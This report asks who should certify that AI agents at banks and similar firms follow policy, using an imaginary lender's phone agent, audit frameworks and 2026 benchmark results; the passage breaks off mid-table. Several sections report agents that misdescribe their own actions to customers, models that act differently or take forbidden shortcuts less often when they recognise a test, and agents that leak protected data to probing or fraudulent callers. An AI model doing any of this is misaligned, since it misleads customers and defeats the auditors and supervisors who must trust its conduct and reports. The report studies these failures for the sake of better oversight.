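# Who should certify that AI systems in regulated industries follow policy

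## What it means to certify that a deployed AI system follows policy

Certification lets people rely on something they cannot inspect themselves. An outside body examines a product, process or organisation against published criteria and issues a certificate if it passes. Banks, insurers and hospitals now run AI systems that answer customers, check documents and prepare decisions. Those systems must follow the law, public supervisors' rules and the firm's own written policies. Whether anyone can certify that they do, and who should, is an open question, partly because "follows policy" can mean several different things.

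### A lender's customer-service agent

Suppose a lender uses an AI agent to answer its phone line. An agent is software in which a language model decides what to say and which tools to use. This one can look up an account, send a form or transfer the call to a member of staff. A vendor supplies the agent, which runs on the vendor's own model. The lender has connected the agent to its customer records and written a policy with three rules. The agent must not disclose account data before checking the caller's identity, must not announce loan decisions, and must hand hardship cases to a person. Hardship cases are borrowers who can no longer keep up their repayments.

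The lender is imaginary, but its agent is fairly realistic. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes an agent at the Canadian-American bank TD that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. Researchers also write policies of this kind to test agents. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a benchmark for conversational agents, includes a bank policy that requires customers to verify their identity before the agent discusses loan or credit details. A full name is not enough, so the customer must also correctly give two of these details: date of birth, email, phone number and address.

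In regulatory terms, the vendor is the provider, the firm that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name. The lender is the deployer, the firm that uses the system in its business. A lender that built its own agent on a rented model could be both. A supervisor oversees the lender and is a public authority that can demand information from firms in its industry and order them to make changes. A certifier, if there is one, is an outside body, and an accreditor vouches for it.

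### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says that the lender's agent follows policy may mean that the policy is adequate, so that an agent that obeyed every line of it would keep the lender within the law and treat customers properly. They may mean that the lender has processes for maintaining compliance, in which somebody owns the policy, tests each new version of the agent, reads a share of the call records and fixes what goes wrong. Or they may be describing what the agent does on actual calls, its governance behaviour. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, makes similar distinctions. Its list of audit questions has separate entries for fitness for purpose, the firm's internal controls and whether the system performs as claimed.

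Proof of one claim is weak evidence for the others. The lender's identity rule, for instance, protects "account data" but leaves open whether the agent may tell a caller that the name was right and the phone number wrong. An agent could obey that rule perfectly and still help an impostor. Similarly, a management-system certificate would show that the lender has a procedure for reviewing calls, but not what the agent said on any of them. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from what was then the international forum of accreditation bodies, notes that people mostly associate certification with two standards of this type, ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, which cover how an organisation manages quality and environmental impact.

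Researchers have begun to measure how far behaviour can drift from a sound written rule. In *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), eleven voice agents played Riley, who handles credit cards for a fictional bank, in 3,300 calls from simulated callers. Riley may read nothing back, not even a name on file, until the caller's answers match. The agents correctly handled all 33 calls in which the caller tried to bypass this check through a branch manager, but only 13 of 33 in which the caller probed to find out which detail was wrong. They did worse still at following steps in order. Riley has to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it, and when callers demanded a replacement with no freeze, the agents handled only 1 of 33 calls correctly.

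These rates don't show how the best current systems would score, since several of the agents ran on a small model from 2025. A single language model graded the calls, and all the authors work for Veris AI, which runs the simulation platform. The useful finding is that an agent can refuse the forbidden action while leaking the protected information, so a tester who checked only for the refusal would pass it.

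The hardship rule can also fail in a way that is harder to notice. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) gave agents identity and money-laundering checks at a bank, where the rules require the agent to escalate some cases and leave others alone. They ran the same tasks with a single agent, a three-stage pipeline, and a coordinator that delegates to subagents. Every component had the full policy text. When a decisive fact had to pass through two handoffs, a 32-billion-parameter open model dropped it from its written summaries in 9 of 16 cases in the pipeline and 22 of 26 with subagents. The single agent made no handoffs, so it could not lose the fact this way. A stronger model, GPT-4.1 mini, dropped the fact once in 30 cases and once in 18.

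Both models are now old, and across the main experiment they completed a task with full compliance in only 8 of 596 runs, so the size of the effect probably won't carry over to a good modern agent. Where the failure occurs matters more. Suppose a borrower tells the lender's agent about losing a job, and the component that takes the call leaves this out of its summary. The component that decides whether to fetch a person then doesn't receive that information. The policy is fine, and a test of the vendor's model by itself might well find nothing wrong. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call it an abstraction error when an assessor examines one part in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. Their proposal covers the developers of the most capable models and not companies that only use them, but they say that high-risk settings need assessments of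 the deployed system as well. Certification for the lender should therefore cover the agent as installed, with its handoffs, its tools and its link to the customer records, though even then no sample of test calls covers every call the agent will take.

### Who assesses, and who signs

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint publication of two international standards organisations, provides the standard vocabulary. It classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed. In a first-party assessment, an organisation assesses itself or something it provides. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in what is being assessed. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

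A vendor that tests its own agent is doing first-party assessment. A lender that tests the vendor's agent before buying it is doing second-party assessment. When the lender reviews its own procedure for hardship calls, the assessment is first-party, because the object assessed is now the lender's own. A laboratory with no stake in either firm can assess both the agent and the procedure as a third party. An outside consultant who acts for the vendor and under its control is still doing first-party assessment. ISO/IEC also count regulators that implement consumer-protection law as second parties, because they represent users' interests.

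ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority. An audit firm that earns most of its income from one vendor may still meet that definition, though most people would want the word to mean more. In a fuller sense, auditor independence means freedom from financial, personal and organisational ties that could bias the findings. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the American non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), Bogen (2025) treats independence as a matter of degree and asks who decides which systems the assessor sees, which questions the assessor may ask, and whether anyone publishes the answers. For example, a third-party auditor is less independent than that label suggests if it may test only a lender's identity check and the lender may withhold its report.

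After testing, someone must issue a statement that the object tested has met stated requirements, a step called attestation. It is called a declaration when the vendor attests to its own agent, and certification when a third party does so. ISO/IEC have no term for second-party attestation, such as the lender's own sign-off on an agent it has purchased. Accreditation is a third party's attestation about the certifier. It covers the certifier's competence, impartiality and consistency in particular kinds of work, but not the lender's agent.

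An attestation also covers only what is within its scope. A certificate for the identity check doesn't show how the system treats a borrower in hardship. ISO/IEC also says that the statement "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". The lender can recover money for a wrong certificate only if a contract or a law provides for it.

Unlike certification, supervision need not end in a certificate. A certifier examines what its client has agreed to show, and its main sanction is to suspend or withdraw the certificate. A supervisor watches the firm for as long as it is in business, and can compel disclosure and change whether or not the firm asked for an assessment.

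### Five questions for any arrangement

Two third-party certificates can differ more from each other than either does from an honest declaration, so the label alone does not show whether a certificate deserves trust. The answers to five questions show how certificates differ.

1. Who writes the criteria? Before anyone can certify the lender's agent, someone must decide what counts as an identity check and which remarks by a borrower make a hardship case. If the lender decides alone, it can write a test it will pass. A legislature can also get this wrong: CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change much in how employers behave. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria, where the company would otherwise preselect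 them.

2. Who tests, and with what access? Anyone can ring the lender's line and listen. A tester who also sees the agent's tool calls can check its words against its actions. That is how Meyer and colleagues caught an agent that told a caller it had cancelled a pending card replacement and ordered a new one, when the record held one new order and no cancellation. Outsiders often don't get this far. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* reports that assessors run into barriers to the systems, components and documentation they need.

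3. Who chooses and pays the tester? Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small organisations, and so are vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies whose products they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues would make assessors disclose financial relationships, standardise the terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and require a waiting period before staff move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay.

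4. Who checks the tester? Accreditation is the usual answer. Brundage and colleagues propose something with more teeth for AI, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" on the model of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies in the United States. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards.

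5. Who bears the loss if the certificate is wrong? Say the certified agent reads out an account balance to an impostor. The loss may fall on the customer, the lender, the vendor, the certifier or an insurer, depending on law and contract. Liability gives a certifier a reason to be careful, and also a reason to sign for less. NTIA records one commenter's view that, if auditors can be liable for false assurance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. "Did the agent check two details before it spoke?" fits that form. "Does it treat borrowers in hardship properly?" does not.

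### What regulated industries already have

A lender that installs a chatbot already has a supervisor, whereas a shop that does so may be subject only to the general law. The lender's duties of confidentiality and fair treatment are the same whether a clerk or a machine answers the phone, and it cannot pass them to its vendor. *Agencies release third-party risk management guide for community banks* (ABA Banking Journal, 2024) reports the three US federal bank regulators' position that using a third party does not diminish or remove a bank's responsibility to operate soundly and obey the law.

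European law is at least as explicit. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs how financial firms manage their technology risks. According to the text of Article 28 reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, firms that buy in technology services "at all times, remain fully responsible" for their duties under the Act and under financial services law. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, adds that firms cannot delegate the Act's duties, and that other contractual arrangements may not impede the audit and access rights the Act provides. A European lender may therefore have legal grounds for getting an assessor into its vendor's systems to test them, whereas an ordinary software customer would have to negotiate that access.

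A certificate is therefore evidence that the lender took care, but it does not transfer the lender's responsibility. If the agent leaks an account balance, the lender still has to answer to its supervisor.

A regulated firm can have a supervisor, however, without having a set test to pass. In April 2026 the American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank relies on a faulty quantitative model. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the exclusion narrowly, with such tools still subject to the risk-management and governance expectations that apply to banks in general. The regulators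 said they would ask for information on banks' use of AI. An American bank with an agent like the lender's thus has a clear duty, but this guidance, at least, gives it no specific method for showing that it has met that duty.

The limits of the duty are also unclear. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a trade paper on third-party risk, criticizes examiners for applying the existing guidance on suppliers inconsistently, and asks how far a bank must directly supervise its suppliers' suppliers. If the lender's vendor rented its model from another developer, the lender would answer to customers for a system whose maker it had never dealt with.

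### The candidates

The vendor or the lender could attest to the agent's conduct. An audit firm paid by either of them could examine the agent. An accredited certification body could assess it against a published standard. For some products, EU law gives this kind of work to notified bodies, which member states designate. The supervisor could run its own tests or order the lender to commission them. A government could license private verifiers and attach legal consequences to their approval. An insurer could inspect the agent before agreeing to pay for its mistakes.

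## What tests and records can show about an AI system's behaviour

Whichever of these candidates certifies the agent will rely on staged calls, records of real calls, or both. This evidence can support an estimate, with a margin of error, of how often the agent breaks stated rules, but it cannot show that the agent never breaks them. The estimate applies to only one version of the system and may no longer hold after the model is updated.

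### From a written rule to a violation rate

Firms write policies for people, who fill the gaps with common sense. A tester has to turn each sentence into something that a program or a reviewer can look for in the record of a call. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of customer-service agents in six regulated fields, uses "rule cards" for this. One card is based on Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments. A bank may require a customer who reports an error by phone to confirm it in writing, but it must say so during the call and give the address. The card records when this duty applies, what the agent must do, what evidence would show that it did, and how to grade it. It requires the agent to give the notice before asking the customer to approve the draft dispute, a deadline the researchers chose themselves so that a grader could find it in a log. They wrote 53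 cards from published regulations, and three senior software engineers checked each one. A certifier would probably want a lawyer to check them too.

The lender's rules need to be made specific in the same way. The identity rule might bar the system from sending any message containing account data, or making any tool call that changes the account, until the log shows two matching details. The hardship rule is harder to specify because somebody has to list the remarks that count as signs of hardship. A customer's mention of losing a job surely counts, and "Things are a bit tight this month" might.

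Huyut (2026) set the scenarios in *The Harness Is the Model* in a simulated retail bank similar to the lender's case. The bank has a forty-section manual whose main rules paraphrase EU law, and the test cases fall on either side of the limits those rules set. For example, the manual gives customers 14 days to withdraw from a credit agreement, and the simulated customers ask to withdraw after 5, 13, 14, 15 or 30 days. Huyut wrote 39 basic situations, gave each two wordings, and ran each wording with and without pressure from an impatient customer and a note about satisfaction targets, for a total of 156 cases.

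A test with a single question and answer is usually too easy. In Huyut's first pilot, which used one-turn calls and a shorter manual, the agents got at least 97% of cases right in every set-up. The main study therefore added a second message, in which the customer argued back whenever the correct answer was no. Huyut scripted this message so that every agent received the same words. Yu and colleagues had a language model play the customer, which made the calls more natural but harder to compare.

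A scorer can check the final state of the bank's records, the conversation, or the log of the agent's actions. The final state alone does not reliably show compliance. In *CXBench*, 582 of 840 runs ended with the right business result, but only 116 of those also followed the required process. A scorer should also count refusals of requests the policy allows, as Huyut did, because an agent that refused every request would commit few violations.

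If an AI agent has an automatic filter, its violations need to be scored with rules separate from the filter's. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into rules that block an agent's tool calls. The paper measures violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules, because checking the filter against itself would be circular.

An AI system's violation rate depends on whether it is measured per action or per conversation. *NOMOS* gives violations as a share of the actions that change a record, whereas Huyut gives them as a share of conversations. If an agent takes ten actions per call and has an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule in each, it will break at least one rule in nearly 10% of calls. *Learning on the Job* (2026) explains that the τ-bench family of benchmarks counts a task as solved only if the agent solves it in all k independent attempts. An agent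 that succeeds in 95% of attempts would succeed eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time.

### What the 2026 benchmarks found

Huyut ran four models in five "harnesses", the software around a model that controls what information it receives, which tools it can call and whether anything checks its actions. In the plain version, where the agent was given the whole policy manual, 9.6% of conversations contained a violation. Adding a second copy of the same model to review each action and message cut this to 6.4%. When the agent had to search for the relevant policy sections, the rate was 11.5%, though the increase could be due to chance. One model ranked first with the reviewer and last with the search tool. Huyut concludes that banks should validate the model and its harness together, which strengthens the case for testing the lender's agent as installed.

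The models applied the lender's own rules fairly well. All four handled every identity case correctly in every harness. They also handled every case of financial difficulty correctly, except when they had to search for the policy, where they got 84% right. Most failures involved rules that need date arithmetic, and accuracy on credit withdrawals was no higher than 71% in any harness. The models were mid-sized, could run on a bank's own premises, and had their reasoning modes switched off, so a stronger system might well count the days correctly.

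Huyut's customers were honest, however, if sometimes impatient. The voice agents that Meyer and colleagues tested leaked information when callers probed for it. In *FraudBench*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested four banking agents against callers who manipulate identity and trust over a whole conversation. Each agent resisted them in between 49% and 65% of 107 tasks, in a preliminary run with one attempt per task. A perfect score with honest callers is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will handle fraudsters.

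The *CXBench* results look far worse than Huyut's. In banking, 94% of runs reached the right result, but only 6% did so compliantly. Strict grading explains part of the difference, since one failed item of any severity fails the whole run. Also, none of the seven models is among today's strongest. The language model that graded the runs flagged 89% of the runs an expert had judged non-compliant and wrongly flagged 15% of those the expert had judged compliant, in a sample of 120. False alarms at that rate can't explain a process failure in 80% of the runs with a correct result, though the researchers had tuned the grader on the same 120 runs, so its error rate on other runs may be higher.

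*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports two more results, at opposite extremes. One small open model committed at least one violation in 151 of 163 customer-service runs, while another model, GLM-5.2, did so in 8 of 60 office tasks. Results vary too much for a single compliance rate to describe AI agents in general, so a certifier can't rely on a benchmark figure and has to test the lender's agent against the lender's rules.

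### How much a clean run of tests proves

Say the certifier does that, makes *n* test calls and finds no violation. If the agent's true violation rate is *p* and the calls are independent, the chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The certifier can rule out any *p* so high that a clean run would have been a fluke, by convention one with a probability below 5%. The boundary lies where

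(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

If a system passes 300 tests without a violation, the certifier can say with 95% confidence that its violation rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 tests without a violation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same figure. One violation among the 2,995 would raise the bound to about 0.16%. Smaller samples can easily miss rare violations. By Kaur's figures, a system with a true violation rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of passing 520 tests without a violation.

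Even a 0.1% violation rate may be too high, because it amounts to 1,000 violations over a million conversations. If those violations are disclosures of account data, the low percentage is unlikely to reassure the lender's supervisor. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests with no violations.

All of this assumes that the calls are independent, but testers rarely write 3,000 unrelated ones. They are more likely to write 300 and vary each one ten ways, by changing details such as the name or mood. An agent that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others too, so the later versions add less information. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 10 and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The 3,000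 tests then provide as much information as about 811 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.37%.

Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the formula is only an approximation, and recommends modelling the dependence directly, for instance with a beta-binomial distribution, which gives a bound of about 0.23% on the same assumptions. If the ten versions always passed or failed together, the certifier would effectively have 300 tests and a bound of 1%. The certifier can't tell from a run without failures which of these is right, because estimating the correlation requires a pattern of failures. The certifier has to estimate it from earlier versions or similar systems instead, and should say so.

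Kaur counts a hundred probes by an expert attacker as one trial when each probe depends on the last reply. That trial can still be strong evidence if the expert reliably breaks bad systems and rarely breaks good ones. To check this, the certifier needs a control, such as a copy of the agent with a planted flaw, and a record of how often the expert finds the flaw.

### When a language model does the grading

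Reading 3,000 transcripts is slow, so testers often have a language model, called a judge, mark each one. Its errors bias the result. Call the share of real violations that the judge flags its sensitivity, and the share of compliant calls that it clears its specificity. The flagged calls are then a mixture of real violations and false alarms, and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

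*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI judges a correction for error rates that epidemiologists have used since 1978. If a judge flags 80% of violations and 1% of compliant calls, and it flags 1.2% of all calls, the true violation rate is (0.012 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or about 0.25%. In 100,000 calls, there would be about 250 violations, of which the judge would catch about 200 and miss about 50. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms.

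The corrected figure depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the specificity were 98.8%, the same flags would imply no violations at all, and at 99.5% they would imply 0.88%. Lee and colleagues estimate the judge's error rates from a sample that people have also labelled, and carry the uncertainty into the final interval. That uncertainty can be larger than the estimate itself. If people label 1,000 compliant calls, they can estimate the specificity to within about 0.6 percentage points, three times the 0.2-point drop that would reduce the estimate from 0.25% to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance also grows steeply as a judge gets closer to guessing. The certifier could have people read every flagged call to remove the false alarms, but this would not find the 50 missed violations among the 98,800 unflagged calls.

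A sensitivity of 80% may also be too high an estimate for the violations that matter most. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations, and two people labelled 120 of them. In 11 of these, the agent had changed the database when the policy forbade it, for example by cancelling a reservation it should have refused to cancel. These 11 conversations had ended politely, and the AI judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the version. A stronger judge passed 6. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations. A simple program caught all 11 by checking whether the task allowed a change and whether the log contained one. However, the program needs the right answer in advance, which testers have for staged calls but nobody has written down for real ones.

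The judge can also receive a false account of what happened. In about 26% of Huyut's conversations with a violation, the agent told the customer that it had not done what it had just done. Typically, it processed a late withdrawal and then said that the withdrawal period had expired. The scripted second message may have prompted this, so the percentage is rough. Anyone who read only the transcript would have recorded a correct refusal, and many call centres check quality by reviewing transcripts.

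A firm's own monitoring can fail for more mundane reasons. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In a batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the automatic quality gate flagged none. The judge's notes often described such problems, but its form had only three headings, and 113 of 114 notes about confirmations or the shopping cart were filed under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the judge's scores and was triggered only by crashes and a few fixed checks. The correction formula cannot be applied when nothing is flagged. A certifier who wants to rely on a vendor's monitoring should therefore find out what triggers an alert, ideally by planting some violations.

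### Tests that the system recognises

Every rate so far comes from test calls. Kaur points out that a clean result on one kind of input puts no limit on the rate for another, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Real callers mumble, change the subject and ring from noisy kitchens. Testers can reduce this familiar sampling problem with better scenarios. The system may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which is a less familiar problem.

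For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and fully ran the pollution controls only while it was running. The cars passed in the laboratory and emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, but a language model can learn to recognise tests during training, and may behave differently in them, without anyone having intended it.

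Models can often detect tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went within months from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from automated behavioural audits, signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the choices got better or worse.

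The closest parallel to Volkswagen is a small experiment that its author calls very tentative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of runs. With one added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the model took the shortcut in 7% of runs. The line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

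AI systems can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test changed little. Telling it what the test was for raised its score substantially if the stated purpose was right and lowered it substantially if it was wrong. So a certifier can't simply assume that test scores overstate how well an agent behaves and adjust them downwards.

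According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. Most research on this problem concerns general safety tests, and a bank's phone agent may be less likely to behave differently when the caller is a tester. Still, the certifier should compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour on real calls, which is a fairly cheap check. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests in the same way, by measuring its cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. To make the comparison, the certifier needs access to real calls as well as the ability to phone the agent.

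### What access adds

If a certifier can test a lender's AI agent only by phoning it, they hear what it says but cannot check what it does. Such calls can catch an agent that reads out a balance too early, but not one that processes a withdrawal and then denies having done so.

With access to the system's configuration (the model version, the instructions, the tools and how the agent receives its policy), the certifier can confirm that the tested agent is the one customers get. Huyut's results suggest that this check matters, since changing how the agent received the policy moved one model from second place to last among the four.

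Internal records include the firm's own test results, incident reports and release decisions. They can reveal tests that the vendor ran but left out of its summary. Production logs that record the agent's actions as well as its words show what real callers asked and what happened to their accounts.

Logs can still lack the fact that determines whether an action followed policy. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) covers cases from office email and file sharing in which compliance depends on information the agent can't see. All five models tested broke the rule in at least 90% of the risky cases, while a checker with access to the organisation's underlying data judged 93% of cases correctly. Similarly, a daughter might call the lender a month after her authority to act for her father lapsed, and the call would look normal in the log.

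Rights of access are also of little use if nobody kept the records, for example because the vendor never stored the agent's tool calls. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, list missing logs and incomplete documentation among the main obstacles to auditing AI.

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and method into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which state how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

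| Level | Time and typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the system, some internal information | Glaring gaps between policy and documentation; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documentation and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper system access, sample logs, incident records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
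| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden systems | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 the authors thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest, with heavy investment. Their very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the higher levels.

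Those prices are for companies that develop the most capable models, and auditing one phone agent should cost much less. The distinctions between levels still apply well to phone agents. At AAL-1 the auditor largely relies on what the company reports. At AAL-2 the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the audited system matches the one in use. Certifying a lender's good conduct on real calls would require something like AAL-2, and a certificate based on a few weeks of test calls should include that fact in its text.

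### How independent the evidence is

An auditor with deep access can still share the audited agent's blind spots or rely on records that someone has altered. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) therefore grades independence from 0 to 3 separately for the party that controls the auditor, the "substrate" (the models, tools and hosting that the auditor's AI shares with the audited system) and the evidence.

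| Grade | Party: who controls the auditor | Substrate: what the two systems share | Evidence: what the auditor relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Same model, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same firm | Different model version, some shared tools or safeguards | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited firm pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
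| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, or fixed checks that anyone can rerun | Records made inside secure hardware, so that the provider can't invent them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 0 if it uses the audited firm's model to review the agent's own reports.

The substrate grade is unusual, and the arithmetic behind it resembles the clustering problem. If the agent and the auditor's AI each miss 10% of faults independently, both miss the same fault 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.44, that rises to about 5%. Ghanem and Al-Bander derive 0.44 from an earlier finding that nine AI judges, from seven model families, were worth roughly two independent votes. Those judges graded text and didn't conduct audits, so the number is only a rough guide.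 It does suggest that adding more AI judges is a poor substitute for a fixed check of the log. Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults various kinds of audit would catch, but those results follow from values they chose, not from measurements.

Taking the minimum has an acknowledged weakness, because a 2 for party and a 2 for evidence measure different things. Publishing all three grades would be sensible, but none of them shows whether the auditors asked the right questions or whether the records were complete. A sealed log that omitted abandoned calls would leave out every borrower in hardship who gave up before reaching a person, so the protocol also requires each important record to include a description of what it covers and what it omits.

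If the lender paid an outside firm to audit the agent using another vendor's model and the agent vendor's ordinary logs, the audit would score 2 for party, 2 for substrate and 1 for evidence, giving it 1 overall. The paper's provisional minimum for high-risk uses is 2 on all three. Signed and witnessed logs would raise the overall score, but a more independent auditor would not. The vendor or the lender has to set up those logs before the calls take place.

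## Attestation by the vendor or the firm that uses the system

The vendor and the lender could each vouch for the phone agent today, without hiring anyone. The vendor would attest to its customers that the product performs as described. The lender would conduct an internal validation, in which its own staff examine the agent, decide whether it may answer the phones, and keep a file that the supervisor can demand to see. Both firms know more about the system than an outsider does, but both also want it to pass.

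### What a vendor's word is worth

ISO/IEC 17050 covers a supplier's declaration of conformity. The signed and dated declaration names the product, the requirements it meets and any limits on its validity. The supplier must also keep documents that support it. For the lender's agent, a useful declaration would give the agent's version, the number of staged calls the vendor ran, and the number in which the agent disclosed account data too early.

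In 2018 IBM researchers proposed "FactSheets" of this kind for AI services. Many developers publish a looser document called a model card, which summarises a model's intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. A model card can help a buyer choose between models, but it is little help in predicting whether the agent will hand over this lender's hardship cases, because the vendor wrote the card without seeing the lender's policy.

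Vendors sometimes make claims that are hard to check. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' charts for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, and settled with the company in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed to explain how it defines and calculates such figures, or to have an independent auditor substantiate them. By the rule of three, a tester would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support the advertised figure. Few hospitals could do that before buying.

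A lender can sue a vendor for breach of contract if a claim in the contract is false. It may also be able to sue for misrepresentation if it relied on a false claim when it signed. But software contracts often include a clause in which the buyer agrees that it relied on nothing outside the contract, so a lender that cares about a test result should have it written into the contract, along with the version tested and the test method.

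Damages may still be small. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, puts the usual cap on a vendor's liability at 12 months of fees, though it gives no source. Suppose that is right, and a false claim wins a vendor a three-year contract at $200,000 a year, half of it profit. The vendor gains $300,000 and risks paying back $200,000. A penalty deters only if its size, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the gain, so this one would fail even if the vendor were certain to be caught. However, the vendor may also lose customers, and many courts won't enforce a cap against deliberate fraud. The cap therefore mostly protects a vendor that sincerely believed a claim it had never properly tested, which is probably the more common case.

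### How banks check their own models

American banks have the most developed form of internal validation. They built it for statistical models, such as those that estimate how likely a borrower is to default. Regulators set out the method in 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and revised it in the April 2026 replacement, SR 26-2.

The Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk relies on "effective challenge", which means that capable people who did not build the model try to find out what is wrong with it. In its 2011 cover letter, the Federal Reserve said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch has the wrong incentives, one who can't follow the mathematics lacks competence, and one whom the head of lending can overrule lacks influence. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) keeps the idea in similar words.

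The validators' work has three parts. The first is to judge conceptual soundness by examining the model's design before the bank relies on it. For a model that predicts whether borrowers will default, they might ask why the developers chose these variables, whether the data include a recession, and how much the estimates shift when an assumption changes. Some models are too complicated for this to reveal much. The regulators now accept that it may be more practical to compare such a model with others, or to measure how interpretable it is.

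Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what later happened. If a model gives each of 5,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank would expect 100 defaults. Suppose there were 140. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 10, so an excess of 40 would almost certainly mean that the model was wrong. In practice, one factory closure can cause many borrowers to default at once, so the validators have to decide whether the model was wrong or the year was unusually bad.

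The third part, monitoring, continues for as long as the bank uses the model. A model built on data from customers who came into branches may do badly once most people apply through an app, even if nobody has changed the code.

SR 26-2 changes the method less than it changes the pressure to follow it.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
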